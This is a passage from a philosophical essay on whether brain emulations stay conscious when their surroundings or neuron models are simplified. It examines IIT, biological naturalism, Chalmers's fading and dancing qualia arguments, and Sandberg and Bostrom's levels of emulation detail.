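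Some patients with continuous-flow heart pumps have little or no pulse and are still conscious, so losing a normal pulse doesn't by itself end experience. But these patients still have living bodies that regulate themselves in many other ways, so their cases are only weak evidence about what else a person could lose and stay conscious.

Seth also thinks the connection between life and consciousness may go much deeper than signals from the heart. Living cells continually rebuild themselves, and he cites evidence that some of a neuron's spikes protect it from a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds. Seth is drawn to the conclusion that consciousness depends on living material itself, which is a stronger claim than that a brain model should include more of this chemistry. If he is right, adding detail won't make a simulation conscious, because a computer can simulate metabolism in any amount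 of detail without metabolising anything, just as nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts rain.

Seth accepts that if computation is enough for consciousness, a virtual body should be enough too. He also says his whole case may be wrong. Replying in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, a suitable machine might have them, and someone would need to work out which ones matter.

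### The physics of the brain

Godfrey-Smith also doubts that a computer program could have experiences like ours, but his objection in the talk is mainly about the physics of the brain. Drawing on the work of the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen, he suggests that two kinds of activity matter for experience: the spikes that neurons send to particular other neurons, and electrical oscillation over large areas of the brain. Each affects the other. Depending on exactly when a neuron fires, it may take part in the activity of one group of cells or another. A brain model that included only the connections and the spikes could miss these effects.

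He also denies that a copy could differ in tiny details and still match the original's experience perfectly. If the process underlying an experience lasts a millisecond longer, he thinks the experience does too, even if nobody could tell. This is stricter than Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal to tolerate errors smaller than the brain's own noise. But that noise presumably changes people's experiences by similar amounts all the time, so errors of that size are no reason to think anything important would be missing. Larger omissions would be more worrying, and on his view the effects would grow gradually with the size of the omission.

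Godfrey-Smith's other objection applies no matter how detailed the model is. He thinks a computer that only writes numbers for the oscillations into its memory represents them but has nothing like them. The machine would need its own version of the process, with the right relations between its parts.

Timing might matter regardless of how detailed the picture is. If a simulator pauses the brain model for an hour to draw a room, the timing within the simulation is unaffected, but the physical activity running the model stops for an hour. If physical timing matters for experience, such pauses could do more harm than replacing the room with a blank wall.

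### Why a silent neuron might count

According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), a conscious experience is identical to a particular structure of causes and effects in a physical system. The theory includes a measure, $\Phi$, of how much the system's parts do together that they wouldn't do separately. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) illustrates the difference between causal structure and function with a machine that keeps a camera pointed at a dot. The machine does the same thing as a person watching the dot, but that is no reason to assume that it experiences space as the person does.

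This structure depends on what its parts could do as well as what they are doing. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a paper that classifies objections to machine consciousness, points out that on IIT even a neuron that isn't firing contributes to the structure.

Suppose neuron C fires whenever neuron A or neuron B has just fired. If C is silent, neither A nor B fired, which leaves only one of the four possible combinations. Now suppose an engineer removes B, which wasn't going to fire anyway. The activity of A and C stays the same, but C's silence now rules out only that A fired. Calculating $\Phi$ is much more complicated, but it also depends on what each part's state implies about what came before and what could come next.

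If an emulated person is in a dark room, many of the cells that respond to light at the edge of her vision may be silent. Under integrated information theory (IIT), those cells could still contribute to her experience of dark space on either side of her. Leaving unlit furniture out of the simulated room wouldn't affect the cells, but deleting them from the brain model because they are silent might change her experience.

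That assumes that each model neuron is a physical part of the machine, as it might be on a chip with circuits laid out like a brain. On an ordinary computer, the same few circuits do the calculations for many neurons in turn. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch suspect that such a computer would not form one large conscious system. Each of its components connects directly to only a few others, so it would probably break down into many tiny systems with very low $\Phi$. They say that simulating a brain does not produce its consciousness, just as simulating a giant star does not bend space around the computer.

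*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that this conclusion doesn't depend on the program, so it also applies to a flawless simulation of a human brain. Even if a simulator computed every atom in the walls, the emulated person would not have a human being's experience.

Under integrated information theory (IIT), matching the brain's sequence of states wouldn't be enough to reproduce its experience either. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three systems, each made of three on/off units. All three behave identically and go through equivalent sequences of internal states, but their units are connected differently. The first two have the same value on a measure of how strongly the units form a single whole, but the second has a simpler causal structure and a lower $\Phi$. The third splits into two smaller systems instead of forming a single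 whole. On IIT, the three therefore differ in experience.

Critics find it troubling that, under IIT, two systems could behave identically though only one is conscious. Adrien Doerig and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that engineers can replace a network that has feedback loops with a longer one that has none but gives the same outputs. According to IIT, the version without loops is not conscious. Doerig and colleagues argue that no behavioural test could show that IIT is right, because both networks would pass all the same tests. Supporters can reply that behaviour was never meant to settle the matter, but they then need other evidence, such as facts about which brain areas support experience, and have to show that it also applies to computers.

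### The field around the chips

The brain's electrical activity produces weak electromagnetic fields. Theorists such as Johnjoe McFadden have proposed that these fields are the physical basis of conscious experience.

A simulation could calculate the strength of the brain's field at every point and store the results as numbers, but the real field around the computer would depend on its circuits and where it kept the data. Replacing a detailed wall with a blank one might change that field slightly, but so might running the same program on another machine. On a theory of this kind, the level of detail is the wrong concern, because even the most detailed simulation needn't produce a field anything like the brain's.

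A more modest claim is that the brain's fields affect when its neurons fire. If so, a good brain model might have to include that influence, as it might any other internal detail. One could accept this without thinking that the fields themselves are conscious.

If the model included the field's influence, the emulated person would describe her experiences just as the original person would have. A sceptic might ask why the field should matter for experience if people would describe their experiences the same way without it. A field theorist can reply that in a living brain the real field helps cause what the person says, while the computer produces the same words in a different way. This reply is consistent, but it means that the emulated person's testimony couldn't show whether she had lost anything.

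### The right organisation in the machine

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, agree with IIT's supporters that the physical machine itself must have the right organisation. But they think a simulation could be conscious if consciousness is computational. They require the machine's states to be real differences in how it works, not labels an outside observer has chosen. Those states must also affect one another as the corresponding brain states do, including when something interferes with them.

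Their example is a system with two variables, $x$ and $y$, and an input $u$, each of which is either 0 or 1:

$$x_{t+1}=y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=x_t\oplus u_t$$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The output is $x$. Kanai and Ma describe three machines that could produce the right outputs. The first has one physical register for $x$ and another for $y$, and updates both at every step. The second has no loops and uses separate components for each step. The third looks up the output in a table that covers every possible history of inputs.

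If someone holds the first machine's $y$ register at 0, the output will be 0 from the next step onwards, whatever the input. To get the same result from the machine without loops, they would have to fix a separate component for every step. The table needn't contain anything that corresponds to $y$. Kanai and Ma conclude that only the machine with two registers has the same internal organisation as the original system. They don't claim that it is conscious, or that having a single lasting component for $y$ matters for consciousness.

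Kanai and Ma's main result is that if experience depends on organisation of this kind, an emulation with the same organisation has the same experience, even if people call it a simulation. They leave open whether an ordinary computer could qualify. They doubt IIT's reasons for ruling it out, because treating the hardware components as the basic units is an outside observer's choice, and a combination of components might be a better unit. They also leave open whether one system could have experiences at more than one scale, which IIT rules out.

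An exact match would be too much to ask, since even biological brains differ in countless small ways. Kanai and Ma therefore consider what follows if small changes in organisation cause only small changes in experience:

$$\text{difference in experience}\le L\times\text{difference in organisation}$$

For example, if differences in organisation and in experience could each be measured on a suitable scale, and $L$ were 2, a brain model whose organisation was off by 0.01 would have an experience off by at most 0.02. Nobody knows how to measure either difference or what $L$ would be, and the assumption would be false if a tiny physical change could transform someone's experience. Kanai and Ma also don't identify how finely the organisation has to match, so an engineer can't yet use their theory to decide whether to model molecules or only neurons.

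They do say that idle machinery, such as a backup device that would have acted only in circumstances that never arose, plays no part in producing the machine's current state, and that removing it makes no difference. The implication for silent neurons is less clear. A program might read a silent neuron's value at every step, just as the first machine reads its register when $y$ is 0. But removing the neuron might leave everything that actually happens the same, as removing the backup would.

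Which details a simulation must preserve also depends on where one draws the boundary of the conscious system. Kanai and Ma allow that the system might include the body or even the surroundings. If it includes the surroundings, a bookcase in the room could be part of the organisation the simulation has to preserve.

### Missing detail or emulation itself

Some of these views give a reason to worry about leaving out detail, while others give a reason to doubt any emulation on an ordinary computer, even one that leaves nothing out.

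| View | Would simpler surroundings matter if the brain model's signals stayed the same? | Could a fully detailed emulation on an ordinary computer have human experience? |
|---|---|---|
| Relational views | Yes, but perhaps only slightly | Perhaps, if virtual objects count as real |
| Sensorimotor view | No | Perhaps, if the simulated body and world respond properly |
| Seth's strong biological naturalism | No, because the emulation isn't conscious anyway | No |
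| Godfrey-Smith's view | No, because his doubts are about the brain | Probably not |
| Integrated information theory | No, because the hardware is unsuitable anyway | No |
| Electromagnetic field theories | Only by changing the field around the chips | Probably not |
| Kanai and Ma's view | Not if the conscious system is just the brain | Unknown |

According to strong biological naturalism, IIT and field theories, the emulated person would lack human experience even if the wall were computed in full, so simplifying the wall can't be the cause. Most objections that do concern missing detail are about a body that doesn't respond properly or a brain model that is too simple. Someone who objects to a simplified wall that sends her the same signals has to hold that the wall itself is part of what she experiences, or part of the system that has the experience.

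## Why might functional equivalence be enough?

If an experience depends only on what happens in the brain, simplifying the rest of the simulation can't change that experience as long as the brain receives the same inputs. This argument covers simplifying a wall or a stomach. It doesn't extend to things that may themselves be part of the brain, such as the nerve cells of the retina, because if they are, simplifying them changes how part of the brain process runs.

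An argument in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) also applies to this case. Chalmers thinks experience depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, and that their material matters only if it changes those effects.

### The principle of organisational invariance

Chalmers describes a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and the rules connecting them. The rules determine each component's next state from the inputs and the previous states of all the components, and the system's outputs from those previous states. This description doesn't specify what the components are made of, so a silicon system could in principle have the same organisation as a brain.

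According to David Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance, if a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organisation "at a fine enough grain" has experiences of exactly the same quality. The grain is fine enough if it determines how the system would behave in any circumstances. For a brain, he thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough, and a coarser level might be too. The two systems must also be in matching states at the time, since otherwise a person would count as having the same organisation as her sleeping twin.

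Opponents of the principle think a system could have the right organisation but no qualia (the felt qualities of experience), or different qualia, such as blue where the original had red. Ned Block imagined the population of China passing signals as neurons do, and John Searle suggested water pipes. Both thought it absurd that such a system would be conscious. Chalmers replies that it seems just as odd for a hundred billion neurons to produce consciousness, but they do.

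He doesn't claim to prove the principle. He accepts that we can describe an unconscious silicon duplicate of a person without contradiction, but argues that the laws of nature probably don't permit such a duplicate. He calls this a plausibility argument and points out that nobody can even disprove the hypothesis that only one being in the world is conscious.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

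Suppose a man with a headache is at a basketball game, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. Engineers replace one of his neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every input as the neuron would. The chip needs converters to exchange electrical and chemical signals with the surrounding cells. When the engineers replace a neighbouring neuron too, the two chips can communicate digitally, without converters. The engineers continue until the man has no neurons left. Chalmers calls the result Robot, and uses the name Joe for someone about halfway through the process.

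If Robot has no experience, something must have happened to the man's experience along the way. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each replacement preserves the functional organisation, so everyone in the series would say and do the same things.
2. If the man has vivid experience and Robot has none, then experience either stops suddenly somewhere in the series or fades.
3. It is implausible that experience stops suddenly.
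4. If it fades, someone in the middle is conscious, rational and attentive, but wrong about almost everything he is experiencing.
5. It is implausible that anyone could be so wrong.
6. So Robot probably has experience after all.

Premise 1 describes the thought experiment, and it may turn out that no real chip could satisfy it. Premise 2 leaves the opponent with two choices. Chalmers supports premise 3 by pointing out that if replacing one neuron could eliminate an entire field of experience, the engineers could make that experience disappear and return by swapping the neuron back and forth. They could then repeat the experiment inside the neuron, until a few molecules determined whether the man was conscious. Chalmers knows of no other law of nature with such a jump.

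Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, mentions a reason not to rely too heavily on the blinking. Some researchers think ordinary consciousness comes in separate frames, and that we don't notice the gaps because we aren't conscious during them. He also discusses Sebastián and Martínez's 2024 proposal that experience might collapse at a tipping point as the number of active neurons falls. He replies that they give no positive reason to think experience works this way, and that in their own equation vividness still passes through every intermediate value before reaching zero.

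Premises 4 and 5 concern Joe. He praises the vivid uniforms, but he may be experiencing only pale pink and murky brown. He complains of a headache when he feels only a slight twinge. He could not correct these mistakes by paying closer attention, because his judgements depend on the same functional organisation as the original man's. Experience also fades when someone falls asleep, but then her abilities and judgements change with it. Chalmers thinks a rational person could not be as wrong about his own experience as Joe would be.

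Searle imagined a patient who finds that he is going blind as chips replace his neurons. He wants to say so, but he hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's brain would support the new belief that he is going blind. The remaining neurons would be doing what they would have done anyway, and the chips would be doing what the replaced neurons would have done. If the patient were horrified, his horror would correspond to no difference in how his brain was working.

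### Switching between two circuits

The fading qualia argument does not rule out inverted qualia. If the man sees red and Robot sees blue, the people in between might see various purples and be right about how vivid their experiences are. Chalmers therefore adds a second thought experiment, called dancing qualia.

He divides the series into ten stages, each replacing a tenth of the brain. Red and blue are too different for all ten changes to be unnoticeable, so at least two neighbouring stages must have noticeably different experiences. Engineers build the silicon circuit that distinguishes those two stages and install it as a backup in the head of the person at the earlier stage. A switch controls whether the neurons or the chips affect the rest of the brain.

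The person looks at a red apple while someone flips the switch. By assumption, his experience changes from red to blue, then back to red when they flip it back. But he goes on exactly as he would have if nobody had touched the switch. He isn't startled or distracted, and he forms no belief that the apple looks different, although he is paying full attention to it.

*Dualism Through Reductionism* contains a similar scene in which the patient holds the button. A surgeon simulates a clump of neurons, and the patient switches between the clump and the simulation until satisfied that there is no difference. The surgeon then removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump. Occasionally, several simulated clumps become one equivalent but more efficient program, the kind of shortcut an emulation might use.

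The patient's satisfaction is poor evidence, however. Chalmers predicts that a real volunteer would report a constant shade of red, and thinks this would be hard to dispute, but the volunteer would give the same report if his qualia were dancing. The thought experiment depends on how hard it is to believe that an attentive person could miss such a change, so performing it wouldn't add much.

Chalmers has another reason for rejecting dancing qualia. Molecules in the brain constantly move and get replaced while neurons keep doing the same jobs. If qualia depended on these molecular details, they might be changing all the time without anyone noticing. He originally considered the dancing qualia argument stronger than the fading qualia argument, but Mogensen reports that he has since reversed that ranking.

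### A cheaper retina

An emulated person is already a program, so engineers would replace detailed code with simpler code rather than neurons with silicon. Suppose the program simulates the chemistry of every cell in her retina, and the engineers want to use less computation for the part that serves the edge of her vision. They replace one cell there with a formula that gives the same outputs for any light and any signals from neighbouring cells, then do the same for the next. Eventually, the whole outer part of her retina runs on formulas and sends the same signals down the optic nerve as before.

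If this made her peripheral experience fade, she would be in Joe's position. She could fix her eyes on the basketball, attend to the spectators at the edge of her vision, and sincerely describe colours she no longer experienced. The simulator could also keep both versions of the retina and switch between them. The rest of her brain model would receive the same signals either way, so the switch could not even make her hesitate when describing what she saw.

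She usually wouldn't be attending to the edge, and Chalmers admits that his argument is weaker there, because qualia might change at the unattended fringes of the visual field without anyone noticing. But he thinks it would be odd if experience depended only on organisation in the centre of attention but on something else outside it. It would be odder still for the retina, because attending to the spectators doesn't turn the formulas back into detailed cells. If her experience of the spectators is unaffected while she attends to them, it is hard to see why the formulas would affect it when she doesn't.

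This reasoning holds even if people may experience very little at the edge of their vision until they attend to it. In that case, she experiences very little there with either retina, so the shortcut still hasn't changed her experience.

Replacing cells one at a time preserves the organisation of the retina down to the cell. Merging them all into one program that turns light directly into nerve signals might save more computation. But nothing inside that program has to correspond to a particular cell, so the organisation is the same only at the level of the whole patch of retina. This difference could affect experience only if the retina is part of the conscious system, rather than just a source of input. Whether it does then depends on how detailed a match in organisation experience requires.

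Removing the colour from the edge of her vision changes the signals her retina sends, so premise 1 is false. Her behaviour can also differ, since she may notice the missing colour if she checks, as people in the colour-removal experiment did once they knew about it. The argument therefore doesn't support this shortcut.

Chalmers's principle doesn't show that the shortcut changes her experience either. The principle is that the same organisation gives the same experience, which leaves open whether a different organisation could too. Someone who thinks the colour was never part of her experience needs a separate argument, such as Dennett's.

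Metamers are images that look the same although they are physically different. If two metamers produce different signals in the optic nerve, it is harder to say how the principle of functional equivalence applies to them. The principle might still apply if the conscious system begins after the stage where the brain discards the difference.

### The same to within noise

Chalmers requires the rules to match precisely, but a real neuron doesn't fire the same number of times every time it receives the same input. Suppose a cell in the retina fires 20 spikes on average in response to a certain light. If the spikes arrive independently at random, the count has a standard deviation, or typical spread, of $\sqrt{20}$, about 4.5.

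If the simplified model fires 20.5 times on average, its error is only $0.5/4.5$, or about 0.11 standard deviations. Someone guessing from a single spike count whether it came from the cell or the model would be right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

If 400 independent cells all have the same error, their total is 8,200 spikes on average instead of 8,000. The errors add up to 200, but the noise partly cancels, so the standard deviation of the total is only $\sqrt{400}\times4.5$, or about 90. In general, an error of $\delta$ in each of $N$ independent cells with noise $\sigma$ produces a pooled error of

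$$\frac{N\delta}{\sqrt{N}\,\sigma}=\sqrt{N}\,\frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

standard deviations. For these cells that is about 2.2, and someone who saw the total could tell the model from the original about 87% of the time. Each part is nearly perfect, but the whole is plainly off.

A later neuron that adds up signals from many cells could respond to this difference. The cells fire 2.5% more spikes, so the effect might be like a slightly brighter light. This is no reason to worry about the person's consciousness, but the shortcut is no longer input-preserving. Keeping the pooled error to 0.11 standard deviations would require each cell's average to be accurate to within 0.025 spikes across 400 cells, or about 0.0005 spikes across all 1.2 million ganglion cells of a retina.

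Real cells may share some of their noise, which makes an error common to all the simulated cells harder to detect. If every pair of the 400 cells had a correlation of 0.1, the total would vary by about 570 spikes instead of 90, and an error of 200 would be only about 0.35 standard deviations. But the model would then have to reproduce the shared noise as well. If each simulated cell had exactly the right average and spread but varied independently of the others, the total would be far too steady, and testing the cells one at a time would never reveal the problem.

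The principle extends to noisy systems if the replacement must give the same probabilities for every combination of outputs and next states. The emulated person's brain model would then go through states that the detailed retina could equally well have produced, though not exactly the states it would have gone through with that retina.

### Could experience change without anyone noticing?

Critics most often attack the premise about self-knowledge. People often fail to notice large changes in what they see, and they can be wrong about their experience even when nothing is changing. One example, from Frankish's *Consciousness is not what it seems* (2025), is the common impression that vision is rich right out to the edges. If people are so wrong about the edges of their vision, perhaps Joe could be wrong about the uniforms.

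A defender of the argument can reply that people can correct these mistakes. Someone who misses a change usually wasn't attending to it, and she sees it once somebody points it out. She can also learn from a simple test how poor her peripheral vision is. Joe is attending, and nothing anyone could show him would change his judgement, so his error would be much stranger than an ordinary lapse.

But the critic can say that Joe is impossible to correct only because of how the thought experiment is set up. Suppose the front of the brain forms judgements about experience using signals from the back. If engineers change the back but keep those signals the same, the front will form the same judgements, whatever has happened to the experience. Similarly, someone whose brain is in a vat, receiving the signals of an ordinary day, can't notice the vat, but this doesn't show that there is no vat.

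I think this reply seriously weakens premise 5, because people's general accuracy about their experience doesn't show how accurate they would be in a case designed to mislead them. The reply is less effective against the simplified retina example, where the change happens before the signals reach either the back or the front of the brain, so both work as before. The critic would have to hold that experience depends on how the retina produces its signals, even when that makes no difference anywhere else.

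Some blind patients insist that they can see, which looks like a real case of someone as mistaken as Joe. Chalmers answers that these patients' powers of reasoning are damaged, while Joe's work perfectly well. Mogensen reports Block's response that Joe's introspection is failing completely, which seems to be a defect. Calling Joe healthy because he is functionally the same as a healthy person assumes that only functional organisation matters to health. Mogensen thinks this objection is fair, though he wouldn't be surprised if someone found a way to repair the argument.

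*On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) defends an even stronger assumption about self-knowledge. It considers replacing one region of a person's brain with a circuit that can't be conscious. If this removed some of her qualia but her brain carried on as before, she would presumably still say she chose the red apple because of how it looked. The paper treats this as close to a contradiction, because people know whether a decision came from conscious awareness or a gut feeling. But the critic doubts that people do know this, and a person's confidence about why she chose an apple can't settle whether she is right.

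### Small steps and vague boundaries

Changes too small to notice can add up to a large difference. Chalmers gives the example of dark red and a slightly darker red, with nine shades between them. If replacing each tenth of the brain shifted the person's experience by one shade, flipping the switch would never produce a noticeable change. He thinks it would be strange if nature allowed only such small shifts. He also expects colour experience to depend mainly on a small area of the brain, which engineers could replace all at once.

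A simplified retina can be tested by switching directly between the original version and the finished one. Testing only each small step is less reliable, because changes too small to notice can easily add up to a large one. Suppose the simulator removes one percent of the original colour from the edge of a person's vision every night, after checking that she can't tell today's view from yesterday's. After a hundred nights the edge is grey, though every step has passed the test. The simulator should have compared each night's signals with the original ones.

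*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents neuron replacement as a challenge to non-physicalist theories of mind, in the form of an induction. The argument is that replacing a single neuron makes a negligible difference, so the person's consciousness stays the same, and repeating the step shows that the all-silicon brain is conscious too. This version is vulnerable to the old objection that negligible differences can add up. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but it doesn't follow that the last grain is a heap. Chalmers avoids this problem by allowing experience to fade gradually, then arguing that nobody could be in the faded state.

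Mogensen thinks we can avoid both fading and sudden loss. He compares the brain to a bronze statue of Aristotle that is replaced with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage there is no fact about whether a bronze statue is standing there, but there is never a bronze statue of anybody else. Similarly, if experience is a pattern of activity in brain tissue, there may be no fact about whether Joe still has the original vivid experience, but he definitely doesn't have a paler one. Joe then isn't a conscious person who is wrong about his experience, because he isn't definitely conscious.

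This requires borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers find impossible to imagine. Mogensen replies that what counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who identifies experience with brain activity should expect borderline cases of experience too. Evolution also seems to have led from unconscious cells to conscious animals with no obvious place to draw a sharp line between them.

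Mogensen's account has to deal with a different order of replacement. If the engineers replaced only the neurons for vision, Joe might still hear the crowd and smell the food while blind and convinced that he could see. Mogensen therefore adds that each part of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to a pattern spanning much of the brain, so Joe's hearing can't stay definitely conscious while the whole pattern becomes a borderline case. Chalmers accepts a view of this kind, with some caveats, so it is awkward for him to reject the reply.

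Other scientists think that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. They can't use Mogensen's reply, but he points out that they need it less. If local activity can be conscious without reaching the parts of the brain that make judgements, people may often be wrong about what they experience, and premise 5 is doubtful anyway.

Mogensen offers an analogy with handwriting for readers who would accept vivid experience ending all at once. Someone repeatedly writes that Teru is wearing bright yellow socks, pressing less hard each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. Perhaps the physical basis of Joe's experience could weaken in the same way without the uniforms looking any paler to him.

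These are good reasons to doubt that the argument shows silicon can be conscious. They matter less to somebody who already grants that a fully detailed emulation is conscious, since an emulated person has no brain tissue to lose. Someone using Mogensen's reply against the simplified retina would have to say that experience requires detailed simulation of cells, and that mixing formulas into the simulation makes it a borderline case. That view is coherent, but anyone who holds it needs a reason to care about detail that makes no difference to what a cell does.

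### Whether the parts can be replaced

All of this assumes that an exact functional replacement is possible. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* notes that even a perfect silicon duplicate of a human body isn't obviously possible, because in air with plenty of oxygen it would breathe out silicon dioxide (sand). A chip in the head would have to reproduce fewer functions than a whole body, but it may still have to do more than pass on spikes. The same paper reports criticism of the "Neuron Doctrine", the view that spikes are all that matters for thought and consciousness. It adds that this criticism could be read as limiting which programs would be conscious, rather than as an argument against digital consciousness in general.

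Chalmers answers that if no chip can do a neuron's job, then no silicon system has the same organisation as a brain, and the principle doesn't apply to any. Because the principle is conditional, it can be true even if its condition is never met. He also allows for replacing glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, if they turn out to matter. This protects the principle but makes it less useful to an engineer, who needs to know whether her program meets the condition.

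She has an advantage over the surgeon with the chips because both of her versions are programs, so she can sometimes prove that a calculation with fewer steps always gives the same result. For example, adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 takes 999 additions, while the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the same total, 500,500, in three operations. The formula is exact for every $n$, so replacing the additions with it introduces no error.

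Few parts of an eye are likely to have such a simple formula. For most, she would have to compare the two versions on many inputs, and she might still miss unusual ones. If the emulated person rubs her closed eyes, she should see the spots of light that people ordinarily see. After looking at a bright lamp, she should see an afterimage that fades at the right speed, so the simplified cells need to match the slow changes inside the original cells as well as their spikes. A model tested only on pictures of rooms could fail on both. Even a perfect match would only show that the simplified eye behaves like the detailed emulation, which might itself have left out something important about the living eye.

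### If any implementation will do

The roboticist Hans Moravec went much further than Chalmers. His *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998) begins with a patient whose brain is kept in a vat and receives signals from a simulated body and world. If doctors replace damaged parts of her brain with functionally equivalent simulations, she may eventually survive as a program with no biological parts. Inside the simulation, it makes no difference whether the computer runs quickly, slowly or intermittently, or whether it stores numbers in binary or Roman numerals. Moravec concludes that simulations with conscious inhabitants "can be implemented in any way at all."

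Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons with tiny people, then having fewer and fewer of them do the job of all the neurons, until a single one keeps track of the whole brain with marks on paper. If the marks still affect one another in the right way, he thinks the system would have the original person's experiences. But he admits that his thought experiment of switching between two circuits in a brain can't directly test a change of speed, since a slow circuit wouldn't fit into a fast brain. He thinks it would be arbitrary for speed alone to alter experience, though he can't rule it out.

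Moravec's next step goes too far. An observer has to translate a computer's states into something meaningful to see what is happening in a simulation. In principle, she could do this with an enormous table that paired every state with a scene. But such a table could also pair the ticks of a clock with scenes from somebody's life. Moravec therefore accepts that anything can count as a simulation of any possible world, and that with the right table the jostling atoms in a rock are a self-aware mind.

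On Moravec's view, simplifying the simulation could not take away an emulated person's experience. Precise simulations, rough approximations, novels and even random gibberish are all images of worlds that exist anyway, and the more detailed ones "simply have a sharper focus". But then there would be no reason to build the emulation, since a rock would serve just as well. He also suggests that someone who simulates people in pain may be no worse than a novelist who writes unhappy characters, because he thinks the suffering exists whether or not anybody runs the program.

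Chalmers's definition of functional organisation blocks this conclusion, because a clock paired with a basketball game has no part that would have changed if the player had missed the shot. Moravec anticipates this objection and says that a book can respond to its reader if it has a page for each possible answer. But then the book contains all the responses, and the clock supplies only the time. Kanai and Ma set a similar requirement. For them, matching only the sequence of events that actually happened isn't enough. They also require the parts that would respond differently in other circumstances to be "load-bearing", meaning that they contribute to what actually happens, so that nobody can make a recording conscious by adding unused machinery to it.

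## What if the brain model itself is simplified?

An engineer who simplifies a simulated wall or stomach can check the result where signals enter the brain model, but there is no single place to check a simplified neuron in the middle of the brain. The neuron sends signals to thousands of other cells, receives signals that depend partly on what it sent, and changes as the person learns. If experience consists of brain activity, simplifying the neuron also changes that activity itself, not just its inputs.

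### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted their list of levels from one that John Fiala presented at their 2007 workshop. From level 4 down, each level tracks everything the level above it does, plus something more.

| Level | What the model tracks | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | What a faculty such as memory does with information | Any match to the brain's anatomy |
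| 2. Brain regions | Each region as one module, wired as in a typical human | Individual neurons, and most of what makes one brain differ from another |
| 3. Averaged networks | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | The timing of single spikes |
| 4. Spiking networks | Each neuron's spikes and the changing state of its synapses | The currents that produce the spikes |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in small compartments of each cell | Most of the cell's chemistry |
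| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites in each compartment | Proteins and gene activity |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active | How proteins join together |
| 8. Protein complexes | The joined proteins and their states | Where they sit in the cell |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | The cell's internal layout | The random behaviour of single molecules |
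| 10. Single molecules | The position of every molecule | Quantum effects |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | Nothing that the list includes |

Models near the top of the table need less computing than those near the bottom, but more understanding of how the mind works. A molecular model would require an enormous number of simple facts, such as where each molecule is. A model made of whole faculties would require far fewer facts, but these would describe how a mind works, and nobody knows them.

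Fiala thought an emulation would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one person's brain, and probably level 6 or below to capture everything ion channels and chemical signals contribute. Two participants suspected that some parts would need level 8 or 9 at first, though most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5. The first emulations may have to be more detailed than later ones because engineers will not yet know what they can safely remove.

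Different parts of one emulated brain can also run at different levels of detail. Carboncopies, a foundation that works towards brain emulation, is developing software that would combine simple spiking neurons with detailed models of ion channels in selected places. The foundation calls the levels at which fine detail stops mattering "as yet open scientific questions".

### How to tell whether a level is enough

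*Is the mind a program?*, an online essay, gives a condition that any adequate level has to meet. Let $x(t)$ be the complete state of the brain and $A(x(t))$ the part that the model tracks. The model needs some rule $H$ that predicts the tracked part from itself and the inputs $I(t)$ alone:

$$A(x(t+1))=H\big(A(x(t)),\,I(t)\big)$$

Suppose a model tracks only which neurons are firing. The same neurons fire at two different moments, but the brain contains more dopamine at the second moment, and the firing patterns a tenth of a second after each moment differ. No rule about firing alone could predict both outcomes, so the model has to include dopamine or something that stands in for it. In a noisy brain, the rule would only have to give the right probabilities.

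Applying this condition requires experiments on living tissue, because a scan shows the size of a synapse but not what happens when a spike arrives there. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), the neuroscientist complains that the workshop's report deals almost entirely with scanning structure. It does not explicitly address system identification, which means working out the rules of an unknown system. Koene considers system identification fundamental to the question of detail. An engineer who does not know the rule a synapse follows cannot tell whether a simpler rule would match it.

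### Is a wiring diagram enough?

The simplest proposal is to copy only the connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, argues that this would leave out too much. The map omits even the electrical connections between neurons. It also omits neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin, dopamine and histamine that change how neurons respond. A neuromodulator can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, or switch an entire circuit on or off.

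Drugs are a more familiar example. A sedative can calm someone within minutes, and a hallucinogen can change what they see, most likely without altering any connections in the brain. The same wiring can therefore go with very different experiences.

Mandelbaum concludes that defenders of emulation must either accept what he calls subneural functionalism or take seriously the biological theory that he associates with Ned Block. Subneural functionalism holds that experience depends on functional organisation at a finer scale than the neuron. If it is true, an emulation might be conscious, but it would need more data than a connectome supplies, perhaps far too much to be practical. The biological theory holds that consciousness needs the brain's own electrical and chemical machinery, which would mean that no program is conscious.

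Mandelbaum's evidence against a bare wiring diagram is convincing, but it is much weaker against Sandberg and Bostrom's levels 5 and 6, which include the effects of modulators and the concentrations of neurotransmitters. Sandberg and Bostrom say an emulation might have to include the more than 200 modulators known in 2008, and most of their workshop's participants, if they favoured level 5 or 6, were already subneural functionalists in Mandelbaum's sense. Emulation becomes hopeless only if the required level is close to individual molecules. The examples of drugs and hormones show only that a model must include how much of each chemical is present and what it does.

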